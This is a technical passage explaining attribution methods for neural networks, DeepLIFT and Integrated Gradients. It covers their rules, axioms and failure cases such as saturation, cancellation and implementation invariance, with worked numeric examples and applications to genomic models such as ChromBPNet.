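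Completeness is also a practical test for bugs, because a correct implementation should satisfy it up to rounding error. *Tangermeme* (Schreiber, 2026) presented a toolkit for analysing trained DNA models, and one of the toolkit's guides, *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, includes an example of this test. The model in the guide predicts where a protein called GATA2 binds to DNA. For the model's total count of binding signals, the sum of the scores differed from the change in output by about 0.0000001. For its second output, the shape of the signal along the DNA, the errors ran from 0.66 to 1.40 because the software had treated a nonlinear custom layer as linear. This layer multiplied the outputs by their own softmax. Once the user registered it as nonlinear, the errors fell to rounding level.

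The faulty maps looked plausible because they highlighted the GATA pattern inserted into the guide's example sequence, though with inflated scores. When the pattern was replaced with a weaker version, the faulty map still highlighted it. The corrected map did not, which matched the model's nearly flat prediction for that sequence. Captum returned the same faulty scores without a warning. Newer Captum code has rules for many operations that its layer-based approach used to miss, including products, exponentials and softmax. The current version of tangermeme's *deep lift shap* function warns by default when the error exceeds 0.001.

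### Saturation and thresholds

The sum of two inputs capped at 1, on which ablation failed earlier, shows the secant slope carrying credit through a ReLU that is off. The network computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i_1 − i_2)

At the baseline (0, 0), the pre-activation is 1, the ReLU returns 1 and y is 0. At the input (1, 1), the pre-activation is −1, the ReLU returns 0 and y is 1. The ReLU is off at the input, so the gradient is zero for both features. The ReLU's secant slope between the two points is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 0.5. The weights into and out of the ReLU are all −1, so each input's multiplier is (−1)(0.5)(−1) = 0.5. Each input differs from its baseline by 1, so each scores 0.5, and the scores sum to 1, the full rise in y.

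An implementation can get this case wrong while appearing to use the right formula. PyHealth, a library for models of medical data, multiplies the derivative by a correction factor meant to turn it into the secant slope, rather than replacing it. No factor can do that when the derivative is zero, so a ReLU that is off at the input passes nothing back, and both inputs in this example score 0. PyHealth also rescales the final scores so that they add up to the change in output. In a larger network, where some scores are nonzero, this rescaling corrects the total, so checking the total no longer reveals the error.

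Thresholds cause a different problem for gradient × input. Take a single ReLU with a bias of −10, so that y = ReLU(x − 10), and a baseline of 0:

| x | Output | Gradient × input | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.01 | 0.01 | 10.01 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | 2 |

When x crosses the threshold, the derivative jumps from 0 to 1 and gradient × input jumps from 0 to about 10, although the output barely changes. The scores would add up to the output only if the bias were given a score of −10. DeepLIFT's slope at x = 10.01 is 0.01/10.01, so x gets a score of 0.01, and this score grows with the output.

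Saturation can also affect the output. Suppose the last step is a sigmoid applied to x_1 + x_2, with a baseline of (0, 0), where the sigmoid returns 0.5. With x_1 = 100 and x_2 = 0, the output is almost exactly 1, and x_1 scores 0.5. With both inputs at 100, the output is practically the same, so each input scores 0.25. The score of x_1 has halved although its effect on the pre-activation is the same, which makes its scores hard to compare between inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore compute scores for the pre-activation, where x_1 scores 100 in both cases. For a softmax, they also subtract a feature's average contribution over all classes from its contribution to each class, because raising every class's pre-activation by the same amount does not change the probabilities.

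### The minimum of two inputs

Rescale can still give misleading scores when inputs cancel each other inside a neuron. A network can compute the smaller of two positive numbers with one ReLU:

min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 − ReLU(i_1 − i_2)

Let i_1 = 5 and i_2 = 3, with a baseline of (0, 0). The pre-activation rises from 0 to 2, so the ReLU's slope is 1. The input i_1 contributes 5 to the output directly and −5 through the ReLU, for a score of 0. The input i_2 reaches the output only through the ReLU and scores 3. If the values are swapped, the ReLU is off and its slope is 0, so i_1 scores 3 and i_2 scores 0.

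When the output is the minimum of two inputs, Rescale credits only the smaller one, even though setting either to zero would make the output zero. The gradient, gradient × input, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients also give all the credit to one input.

The example also brings back the kind of jump that DeepLIFT removed from the threshold case. Rescale gives all the credit to the second input at (5, 4.99) and to the first at (4.99, 5), although the inputs have hardly changed and the output is 4.99 both times. The ReLU's total contribution changes smoothly, so the jump comes from how Rescale divides it between the two inputs.

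Rescale goes wrong because it applies one slope to all of the neuron's inputs. The pre-activation of 2 is the sum of +5 from i_1 and −3 from i_2, and the neuron would respond differently to each alone. The −3 alone would have no effect, since the ReLU would stay off. It changes the output only because i_1 raises the pre-activation above zero.

The 2017 version of DeepLIFT added a second rule for nonlinearities, RevealCancel, to deal with such cases. It groups the changes that enter a neuron by sign. Let P be the sum of all the positive changes w_i Δx_i and N the sum of all the negative ones, so that the pre-activation moves from z̄ to z̄ + P + N. The effect of P on the neuron depends on whether P arrives before or after N:

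- If P comes first, its effect is f(z̄ + P) − f(z̄).
- If N comes first, the effect of P is f(z̄ + N + P) − f(z̄ + N).

Neither order has a better claim than the other, so RevealCancel takes the average. It treats N in the same way, which gives

Δy⁺ = ½[f(z̄ + P) − f(z̄)] + ½[f(z̄ + N + P) − f(z̄ + N)]

Δy⁻ = ½[f(z̄ + N) − f(z̄)] + ½[f(z̄ + P + N) − f(z̄ + P)]

When the two lines are added, f(z̄ + P) and f(z̄ + N) cancel and the total is f(z̄ + P + N) − f(z̄), the whole change in the neuron. Completeness therefore still holds. In the example, P is 5 and N is −3:

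| Order | Effect of the +5 | Effect of the −3 |
|---|---|---|
| +5 first | 5 | −3 |
| −3 first | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 3.5 | −1.5 |

The network subtracts the ReLU's output from i_1, so i_1 scores 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 and i_2 scores 1.5, each half of the minimum. The same calculation gives each input half of min(i_1, i_2) for any two positive numbers, so the scores no longer jump at i_1 = i_2.

Dividing by P and N gives two multipliers, here 3.5/5 = 0.7 for the positive changes and −1.5/−3 = 0.5 for the negative ones. Every neuron now has a positive and a negative part with separate multipliers, so the Linear rule has to sort these parts too. A neuron's whole difference goes into P at the next layer if w_i Δx_i is positive, and into N if it is negative. If the difference is exactly zero, it may still have two nonzero parts that cancel, so half of the weight goes to each side. The calculation is still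 a product of matrices, but with two entries per neuron.

Averaging over orders is the idea behind Shapley values, a concept from cooperative game theory. A player's Shapley value is the average change the player makes by joining, taken over every order in which the players could join. Treating each input feature as a player would give a principled split for the whole network, but the number of orders grows factorially with the number of features. RevealCancel considers only two players, P and N, at each neuron, so it approximates the Shapley values of the inputs with little computation.

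A drawback of RevealCancel is that it can produce noisy scores when a neuron is off because the signal is weak. Suppose a ReLU has a pre-activation of −2 on the baseline, with P = 3 and N = −2. Its pre-activation on the input is −1, so the neuron is off in both cases and Rescale passes nothing back. Because P alone would have switched the neuron on, RevealCancel gives P a score of 0.5 and N a score of −0.5. If the neuron detects a pattern and its threshold is there to screen out chance resemblances, these scores are noise. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend Rescale for such neurons.

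### The 2017 experiments

Shrikumar and colleagues first compared the methods on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, which classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly. The task was to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6, by erasing pixels. For each of 1,000 images, they subtracted each pixel's score for the target class from its score for the original class. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), and measured how far the log-odds shifted towards the target class.

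RevealCancel shifted the log-odds more than any other backpropagation method in the comparison, and replacing it with Rescale made the results worse. Guided backpropagation did poorly, perhaps because it discards the negative signals that distinguish one class from another. Integrated Gradients performed about as well as gradient × input, and raising its number of steps from 5 to 10 made no difference. Shrikumar and colleagues concluded that saturation and thresholds rarely cause problems in MNIST networks. If so, RevealCancel's advantage on this task came from how it handles cancellation, and the secant slope contributed little.

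The second experiment used artificial DNA, so the correct answer was known in advance. Cells control their genes partly through proteins that attach to DNA at short patterns of letters, called motifs. The group generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of the motifs for two such proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only the GATA1 motif, a quarter only the TAL1 motif and a quarter neither. A small convolutional network learned three yes-or-no tasks: whether the GATA1 motif was present, whether the TAL1 motif was present, and whether both were.

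The researchers then found the five places in each sequence that best matched each motif, and compared how strong each match was with the total score each method gave it. A good method should give TAL1 high scores on the TAL1 task and low scores on the GATA1 task, with higher scores for better matches. On the task that requires both motifs, it should score each motif higher when the other is also present.

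Guided backpropagation × input gave TAL1 positive scores on the GATA1 task, and on the joint task its scores for TAL1 were no higher when GATA1 was also present. Gradient × input showed the threshold problem, with scores that rose abruptly once a match reached a certain strength and then hardly differed between good and very good matches, so some weak chance matches scored far too high. Scores from Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT rose more gradually.

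The joint task resembles taking the minimum of two inputs, because a strong GATA1 signal doesn't count unless TAL1 is also present. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale all missed TAL1 in some of the sequences that contained both motifs. RevealCancel corrected this. The cleanest maps came from using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer, where the network combines evidence about the two motifs, and Rescale in the convolutional layers, where neurons detect motifs and those that stay off mostly carry noise.

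The method's inventors ran both experiments on small networks. For the DNA experiment, they also chose a task with exactly the kind of interaction RevealCancel was built for. The results are good evidence that the failures in the worked examples can happen in trained networks, but we can't infer much from them about how often those failures happen in large ones.

### DeepLIFT in genomics

DeepLIFT is now a standard tool in genomics. *Machine learning tools for deciphering the regulatory logic of enhancers*, a review from August 2025, lists it as one of two state-of-the-art approaches to interpreting models of regulatory DNA. The other, TF-MoDISco, takes attribution scores as input and groups high-scoring stretches from many sequences into recurring motifs.

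The largest recent example is the atlas in *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*. Liu, Jessa and colleagues (2026) measured gene activity and chromatin accessibility, which is how open a stretch of DNA is to proteins, in 817,740 fetal cells from 12 organs. They trained convolutional networks called ChromBPNet to predict accessibility from 2,114 letters of DNA sequence, with five models for each of 189 cell types, or 945 in all. On DNA the models had not seen, the median correlation between predicted and measured signal was 0.78.

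DeepLIFT then scored every letter for its contribution to the prediction, separately for each cell type, and TF-MoDISco condensed the scores into 508 motifs. 493 had positive scores, meaning they raise the predicted accessibility, and 15 had negative scores. Several matched motifs in existing databases, and 38 resembled no known motif. Two GATA motifs had high scores in a stretch of DNA that is active in the precursors of red blood cells in the fetal liver, which fits GATA1's essential role in making those cells.

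Matches with known biology are good evidence that the scores identify real binding patterns. But TF-MoDISco pools many sites, so a motif can emerge clearly even if the scores at any single site are unreliable. The matches are weaker evidence that the scores at individual positions are reliable, which matters when researchers use the same models to ask what a particular genetic variant does.

Laboratories have settled on similar baselines, made by shuffling the sequence itself in a way that preserves how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs. This destroys the motifs but keeps the general composition. *ChromBPNet* makes 20 such shuffles for each sequence and averages the 20 sets of scores. *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements*, a 2025 study of where proteins sit on DNA, does the same, and tangermeme uses 20 shuffles by default. *UniChrom* (2026)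 and *ETNet* (2025) apply DeepLIFT with shuffled baselines to models, in ETNet's case a transformer, that predict which distant pieces of DNA touch each other.

Running 20 baselines for each of a million sequences is feasible because each comparison needs only one backward pass. *Multimodal deep learning enhances genomic risk prediction for cardiometabolic diseases*, published in October 2026, uses DeepLIFT to score how much single DNA variants influence a person's predicted disease risk. The researchers chose DeepLIFT over SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, because it needed much less memory. Their baseline sets each variant to its average value in the study population.

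Much of this software supports only Rescale. The original code, kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, also supports RevealCancel and uses the mixture from the DNA experiment as its default for genomics. But it was built for older frameworks and handles few types of network. For other models, its documentation recommends Captum, DeepSHAP or DeepExplain, none of which includes RevealCancel. RevealCancel is hard to add by overriding backward functions because it needs two numbers per neuron and the separate sums P and N. A standard backward function passes down only one number per neuron and has no information about which inputs made up the pre-activation. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes an R package that supports both rules.

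As a result, the failure on the minimum function still matters. Proteins often bind DNA cooperatively, so a model may need two motifs together, as in the joint task of 2017. Rescale can miss one of them. Captum splits the credit equally if the programmer writes the minimum as a single operation, but not if the network builds it from a ReLU, so the scores depend on how the function is implemented. Researchers can also study cooperation without attribution scores, by running the model on synthetic sequences with different arrangements of motifs and comparing the predictions.

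Cancellation can also happen at the output. Models such as ChromBPNet predict a profile with one value for each position along the DNA, and researchers usually reduce this profile to a single number before computing scores. *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026) instead uses DeepSHAP to compute separate scores for each output position, which gives a grid showing how much every letter contributes to every position in the profile.

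In a stretch of fruit fly DNA, the grid showed that a repeat of the letters C and A lowered the predicted accessibility at its own location and raised it on both sides. These effects cancelled out in the usual scores for the total signal, so the repeat scored about zero. McAnany and colleagues then replaced 712 such repeats with random letters and ran the model again. The dip and the rises beside it flattened out, while the total signal stayed about the same. The usual score was therefore correct for the total, even though the repeat clearly affected the profile.

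## Integrated Gradients: averaging the gradient along a path

DeepLIFT makes a single backward pass with changed slopes, while Integrated Gradients runs ordinary backpropagation at many points between the baseline and the input. Each feature's score is its average gradient over those points, multiplied by the difference between its input and baseline values.

Sundararajan and colleagues at Google doubted that experiments could settle which attributions are right. If someone alters the highest-scoring pixels of a photograph and the network's output drops, the pixels may have mattered, or the altered photograph may look like nothing the network saw in training. Every test the researchers could think of left some doubt about whether an odd result came from the altered data, the model or the attribution method. They therefore wrote down properties that an attribution method should have, which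 they called axioms, and designed Integrated Gradients to satisfy them.

### The formula

The method moves from the baseline x̄ to the input x in a straight line. After a fraction t of the way it has reached the point x̄ + t(x − x̄). The score of feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − x̄_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x̄ + t(x − x̄)) dt

Since t runs over an interval of length 1, the integral is simply the average of the partial derivative along the line.

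We can apply this to the two-input network from earlier, with (1, 2) as the baseline and (2, 1) as the input, so the points on the line are (1 + t, 2 − t). The first hidden unit's pre-activation is 5 − t, so it stays on. The second unit's is 1 − 2t, so it switches off halfway. The gradient is (−2, 11) over the first half and (3, 6) over the second, which averages to (0.5, 8.5). The input differences are 1 and −1, so the scores are 0.5 and −8.5, which add up to −8, the full change in the output.

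Completeness holds in general because of the fundamental theorem of calculus: integrating a function's derivative gives the function's total change. Let h(t) = F(x̄ + t(x − x̄)) be the output along the line. By the chain rule,

h′(t) = Σ_i (x_i − x̄_i) ∂F/∂x_i (x̄ + t(x − x̄))

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is F(x) − F(x̄). Integrating the right side one term at a time gives the sum of the scores.

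For a network with several outputs, the method amounts to averaging the Jacobian along the line from x̄ to x and multiplying the average by x − x̄. Like DeepLIFT's matrix M, the averaged Jacobian gives the exact change in output for the step from x̄ to x but may be wrong for any other step.

Sundararajan and colleagues' proof assumes only that F is continuous and has derivatives almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase, for example, is a continuous curve that climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so its average slope is 0 rather than 1. They prove completeness for functions whose rate of change is bounded, which covers common networks, as long as the gradient exists at almost every point of the path.

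That last condition fails for max(x_1, x_2) on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the function has a kink wherever x_1 = x_2 and the whole line lies on that kink. Integrated Gradients is undefined there, but software will still return a value, which depends on how the programmer writes the maximum. Under the convention that ReLU has slope 0 at zero, x_2 gets all the credit if the maximum is written as x_2 + ReLU(x_1 − x_2), and x_1 gets all of it if the maximum is written as x_1 + ReLU(x_2 − x_1).

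The scores can also jump near such a kink. If the input is (1.01, 1), x_1 gets all the credit for the maximum, but if it is (1, 1.01), x_2 gets all of it. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that ReLU and max functions can make the scores hypersensitive to the input in this way. It also proves that the scores change gradually if the gradient does.

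### Computing the integral

In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over m equally spaced points:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x̄_i) · (1/m) Σ_(k=1…m) ∂F/∂x_i (x̄ + (k/m)(x − x̄))

Implementing this requires a loop around the standard gradient function but no changes to the network. With m = 1 and a baseline of zero, the formula uses the gradient only at the input, so it reduces to gradient × input.

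Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation model. They advise developers to compare the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(x̄) and to add steps if the two are not close.

The one-ReLU function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows how the error shrinks. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the correct score is 1:

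| Steps | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0.9 |
| 300 | 0.993 |

The result depends on where the points lie as well as how many there are. If the program takes the gradient in the middle of each step instead of at the end, 20 steps give exactly 1.

The sum check catches the error here because there is only one feature. With thousands of features, errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total. For ReLU networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, avoid the approximation with an algorithm that cuts the line into pieces on which the network is exactly linear. The gradient is constant on each piece, so the integral is a finite sum of gradients, each weighted by the length of its piece. The two-input example had two pieces of equal length. Compared with these exact values, earlier rules for choosing the sample points had relative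 errors of 25% to 45%, and a better sampling scheme was more accurate with less computation. *SyReNN* (2021), a tool for analysing networks, computes exact scores in the same way.

### The axioms

Sensitivity has two parts. First, if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient breaks this rule on the one-ReLU function, where it gives x a score of zero. Second, a feature that the function doesn't depend on must get a score of zero. Economists call this the dummy axiom.

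For Integrated Gradients, completeness guarantees the first part because a feature with the same value in the input and the baseline scores zero. If only one feature differs, its score must equal the whole change in output. Lundstrom and colleagues note that completeness does not guarantee this for attribution methods in general, since a method could attribute the change in output to a feature whose value stayed the same.

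Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores, however differently they are built. Integrated Gradients satisfies it because partial derivatives depend only on the function the network computes. By the chain rule, backpropagation gives the same derivatives whichever intermediate steps it uses.

The linearity axiom requires that if a model's output is a·F + b·G, its scores are a times the scores for F plus b times the scores for G. F and G can themselves be nonlinear. The scores for the average of two networks must be the average of their scores, and the scores for the difference between two class outputs must be the difference between their scores. Guided backpropagation does not satisfy the axiom.

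Symmetry requires two features to get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline. For example, if a model computes the sigmoid of x_1 + x_2, and both features are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the input, they must get equal scores.

### Cost sharing and the claim of uniqueness

Economists had already studied this problem as a question of how to share costs. Several participants share a project, F(x) is the cost of meeting their demands x, and their shares must add up to the total cost. According to *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (McLean, Pazgal and Sharkey, 2004), Billera, Heath and Raanan built a pricing rule for such cases on Aumann and Shapley's theory of games with very many small players. Under Aumann–Shapley pricing, all demands grow from zero in proportion, and participants pay,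 for each unit they demand, the average marginal cost of their demand along this path. Their shares equal the Integrated Gradients attributions for F with a baseline of zero demand.

Demands could also grow in some other order. For any path γ(t) from the baseline to the input, the score of feature i is

∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (γ(t)) γ_i′(t) dt

The proof of completeness works for every such path, so the scores always add up to the same total, but how it is split between the features depends on the path. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with F = x_1·x_2 and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The score of x_1 is the area under the path, and the score of x_2 is the area above it. A straight line gives each feature 1/2. The curve x_2 = x_1² gives 1/3 to x_1 and 2/3 to x_2, and raising x_1 all the way before x_2 gives 0 to x_1 and 1 to x_2.

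Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved that every cost-sharing method satisfying additivity and the dummy axiom is a path method or an average of path methods. Sundararajan and colleagues applied this result to neural networks, stating that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy axiom, linearity and completeness, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

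"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" acknowledged that averages over several paths could also satisfy its axioms. One such average is the Shapley value, where each order of switching the features from baseline to input is a separate path. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! such orders. The Shapley value also requires evaluating the model on mixtures of input and baseline that may look very unlike the training data.

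Both steps of the uniqueness argument turned out to need extra conditions. Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as a feature increases, so attribution methods have to allow negative scores. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this also allows methods whose paths double back. For F = x_1·x_2, for example, a path can go once around the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to the start, and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Its scores are −1 for x_1 and 2 for x_2. The method satisfies all four axioms, yet it gives x_1 a negative score even though raising x_1 never lowers the output, which no average over paths that only move forward could do.

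They repaired the theorem with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no score may be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values to their input values. Together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, it allows exactly the methods that average attributions over paths on which no feature reverses direction. They found the same gap in two other uniqueness claims, both from 2020. Their paper left open whether the original four axioms limit methods to averages over paths of any shape.

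The claim about the straight line failed because the symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas constructed a method that follows a straight line in those cases and a curve in others. This disproves uniqueness, though they call the method artificial and see no reason to use it.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) gave repaired versions in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, which the Journal of Machine Learning Research published in 2025. One version adds affine scale invariance, which requires scores to stay the same when a feature changes units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius. This forces the path to keep the same shape for every input and baseline, so a method can no longer use a straight path in some cases and a curved one in others.

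| Methods considered | Conditions that only Integrated Gradients meets |
|---|---|
| Single paths that never double back | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All baseline methods | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All baseline methods | Completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom, symmetric monotonicity |
| All baseline methods, on smooth functions | A set way to split products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

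Proportionality requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one model is everywhere at least as sensitive to feature j as another model is to feature i, then j must score at least as much per unit of change in the first model as i does in the second. This condition needs a small adjustment for ReLU networks.

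The last row of the table concerns functions such as x_1^100 · x_2. At the input (2, 2), with a baseline of zero, the output is 2^101. The Shapley value gives each feature half of this, because the output is zero if either feature is zero. Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of the output to x_1 and 1/101 to x_2, in proportion to their powers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the Integrated Gradients split fairer.

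These theorems are sound, but only someone who accepts their axioms will find them persuasive. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality makes more sense for investors who all put in money than for a model's features. They also note that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property, and doubt that there is a single best attribution method. *Interpretability: Integrated Gradients is a decent attribution method*, a LessWrong post, argues for uniqueness from consistency under changes of coordinates, but its proof starts from Friedman's theorem and so relies on the step that Lundstrom and colleagues dispute.

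*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that once the path is fixed, the integral above is the only rule that meets a short list of axioms. One of these axioms is that a feature's score may depend only on that feature's own contributions along the path. Choosing the path and choosing the baseline are separate modelling decisions.

### How it relates to DeepLIFT

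In the two-input example, Integrated Gradients gave 0.5 and −8.5, exactly the scores that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gave earlier. The two methods always agree in networks with one hidden layer of one-input nonlinearities and a linear output. Write such a network as

F(x) = Σ_k v_k f(z_k) + c, where z_k = Σ_i w_ki x_i + b_k

The pre-activations are weighted sums of the inputs. When the input moves in a straight line at a constant speed, so does every pre-activation, and after a fraction t of the way it is z̄_k + t(z_k − z̄_k). The formula for Integrated Gradients becomes

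IG_i = (x_i − x̄_i) Σ_k v_k w_ki ∫₀¹ f′(z̄_k + t(z_k − z̄_k)) dt

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral equals [f(z_k) − f(z̄_k)]/(z_k − z̄_k). This is the secant slope, so the whole expression is the Rescale score. The result holds for any baseline and a step of any size, but not if the output passes through a sigmoid or softmax, because that adds another nonlinear layer.

With two hidden layers, Integrated Gradients averages a product of slopes and DeepLIFT multiplies averaged slopes:

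Integrated Gradients: ∫₀¹ W_3 D_2(t) W_2 D_1(t) W_1 dt

DeepLIFT: W_3 S_2 W_2 S_1 W_1

Consider one route from an input feature to the output, through neuron k in the first hidden layer and neuron j in the second. Let d_k and d_j be their slopes at each point of the path, and s_k and s_j their secant slopes. In the first layer s_k is still the average of d_k, so the weights along the route get multiplied by factors that differ by

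avg(d_j·d_k) − s_j·s_k = cov(d_j, d_k) + [avg(d_j) − s_j]·s_k

The covariance is positive if the two neurons tend to be steep on the same parts of the path. DeepLIFT leaves it out because it computes each neuron's slope separately. The other term appears because neuron j's pre-activation may no longer move at a constant speed, or even in one direction. Integrated Gradients weights all parts of the path equally, while neuron j's secant slope gives more weight to stretches where the pre-activation moves fast and negative weight to stretches where it moves backwards.

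Ancona and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as an approximation to Integrated Gradients that takes one step instead of many. In their experiments the approximation was usually good, except in networks that multiply neurons together, such as recurrent networks with gates. Their example is ReLU(x_1 − 1) · ReLU(x_2). At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 2. Integrated Gradients gives x_1 a score of 4/3 and x_2 a score of 2/3. DeepLIFT, with secant slopes at the ReLUs and the ordinary derivative at the multiplication, gives each feature a score of 2. Its scores add up to 4, twice the actual change in the output.

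### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues use a pair of small networks to show that DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x_1) − 1 − ReLU(x_2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x_1 − 1) − ReLU(x_2))

The two networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 after the ReLU on x_1 or before it. This changes the input to the outer ReLU only when x_1 is below 1. In that case the input is zero or negative in both networks, so both return 0. Their outputs are therefore the same for every input.

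Both networks output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). The straight line from the baseline to the input is (3t, t), with t going from 0 to 1. Along it, both outputs stay at 0 until t = 0.5 and then rise as 2t − 1. The gradient is (0, 0) over the first half and (1, −1) over the second, so its average is (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying by the input gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

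DeepLIFT uses the secant slope of each ReLU. In f, the pre-activations of the inner ReLUs go from 0 to 3 and from 0 to 1, so their slopes are 1. The outer ReLU's pre-activation goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its slope is 0.5. The scores are 3 · 1 · 0.5 = 1.5 and 1 · 1 · (−1) · 0.5 = −0.5, the same as before.

In g, the pre-activation of the ReLU on x_1 goes from −1 to 2 and its output goes from 0 to 2, so the slope is 2/3. The outer ReLU's pre-activation goes from 0 to 1, and its slope is 1. The scores are now 3 · 2/3 · 1 = 2 and 1 · 1 · (−1) · 1 = −1.

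| | Score of x_1 | Score of x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, f | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, g | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, f | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, g | 2 | −1 |

All four pairs add up to 1, so checking the sum would not reveal the disagreement. The disagreement comes from the outer ReLU of g. Along the path from the baseline to the input, its pre-activation falls from 0 to −1/3, returns to 0 halfway and then rises to 1. The unit is off for the first half of the path, but DeepLIFT uses only the two endpoints and so treats the unit as if it had been on throughout.

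The paper lists layer-wise relevance propagation as another method that fails this test. But the epsilon rule, in the form described earlier, passes it in ReLU networks because it equals gradient × input there, which gives (3, −1) for both f and g. Those scores add up to 2, so gradient × input fails on completeness. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution fail on sensitivity. In f, the signal that reaches the ReLU on x_2 is never positive, so both methods discard it and always give x_2 a score of zero, even where raising x_2 lowers the output.

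### Whether invariance is a virtue

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that credit for an output depends only on how the output relates to the inputs, not on the wiring in between. They add that a network with more parameters than it needs can compute the same function with different weights, and that it would be undesirable for the explanation to depend on which weights training may happen to reach. This seems right when the explanation is for someone affected by the output. If two insurers' models produce the same premium for every possible customer, the insurers should not give a customer different reasons for it.

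DeepLIFT's failure may matter less in practice than the example suggests. The most familiar ways to rewrite a ReLU network without changing its function are to reorder the neurons in a layer and to multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Neither changes the Rescale scores. The scores can change when a rewrite moves a threshold from one layer to another, as in f and g, or builds a minimum out of ReLUs.

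Exact equivalence is also a very narrow condition. Two separately trained classifiers might agree on every real photograph but disagree on the dimmed photographs between a black baseline and the input. The axiom then does not apply, and Integrated Gradients can give the two classifiers different scores for the same photograph and output. Invariance does not conflict with the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, because randomising the weights also changes the function.

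Invariance is a limitation for someone who wants to know how a network works inside. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain that the axiom requires attributions not to depend on any aspect of the implementation. Since f and g get identical scores, the scores don't show where each network subtracts the 1.

DeepLIFT's scores do differ between the two implementations, and those for g match what happens inside it, where the unit for x_1 adds 2 and the unit for x_2 subtracts 1. But the scores don't show where the threshold is either, so they don't explain how the implementations differ. A reader who compared (1.5, −0.5) with (2, −1) might well conclude, wrongly, that the two networks respond differently to x_1.

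A more direct way to study a network's mechanism is to score its parts. Lundstrom and colleagues discuss conductance, an extension of Integrated Gradients that divides the change in output among the neurons of a chosen layer. Because the scores are assigned to neurons, they depend on how the network is built.

Input scores can still hint at a flaw inside a network. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts how molecules behave, several atoms in the same molecule got identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms. The cause was a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs. Atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond therefore contributed identically, whatever their neighbours were. The flaw showed up in the scores because it affected the network's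 function, but the researchers had to examine the architecture to identify it.

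## Choosing the baseline and the path

DeepLIFT measures every secant slope between the baseline and the input, and Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path that starts at the baseline. Both methods' scores describe the change from baseline to input, so changing the baseline changes what they measure. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

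A model with two pixels shows how much depends on the answer. Let x_1 be the brightness of a spot and x_2 the brightness of its surroundings, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The model detects dark spots:

f(x) = ReLU(x_2 − x_1)

For a black spot on a white background, the input is (0, 1) and the output is 1. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients give the same scores here:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of the spot | Score of the surroundings |
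|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each baseline is a plain image without a spot, and each pair of scores adds up to 1. With the black baseline, the spot scores zero even though the model responds to dark spots, because both methods multiply by x_i − x̄_i, which is zero for every black pixel.

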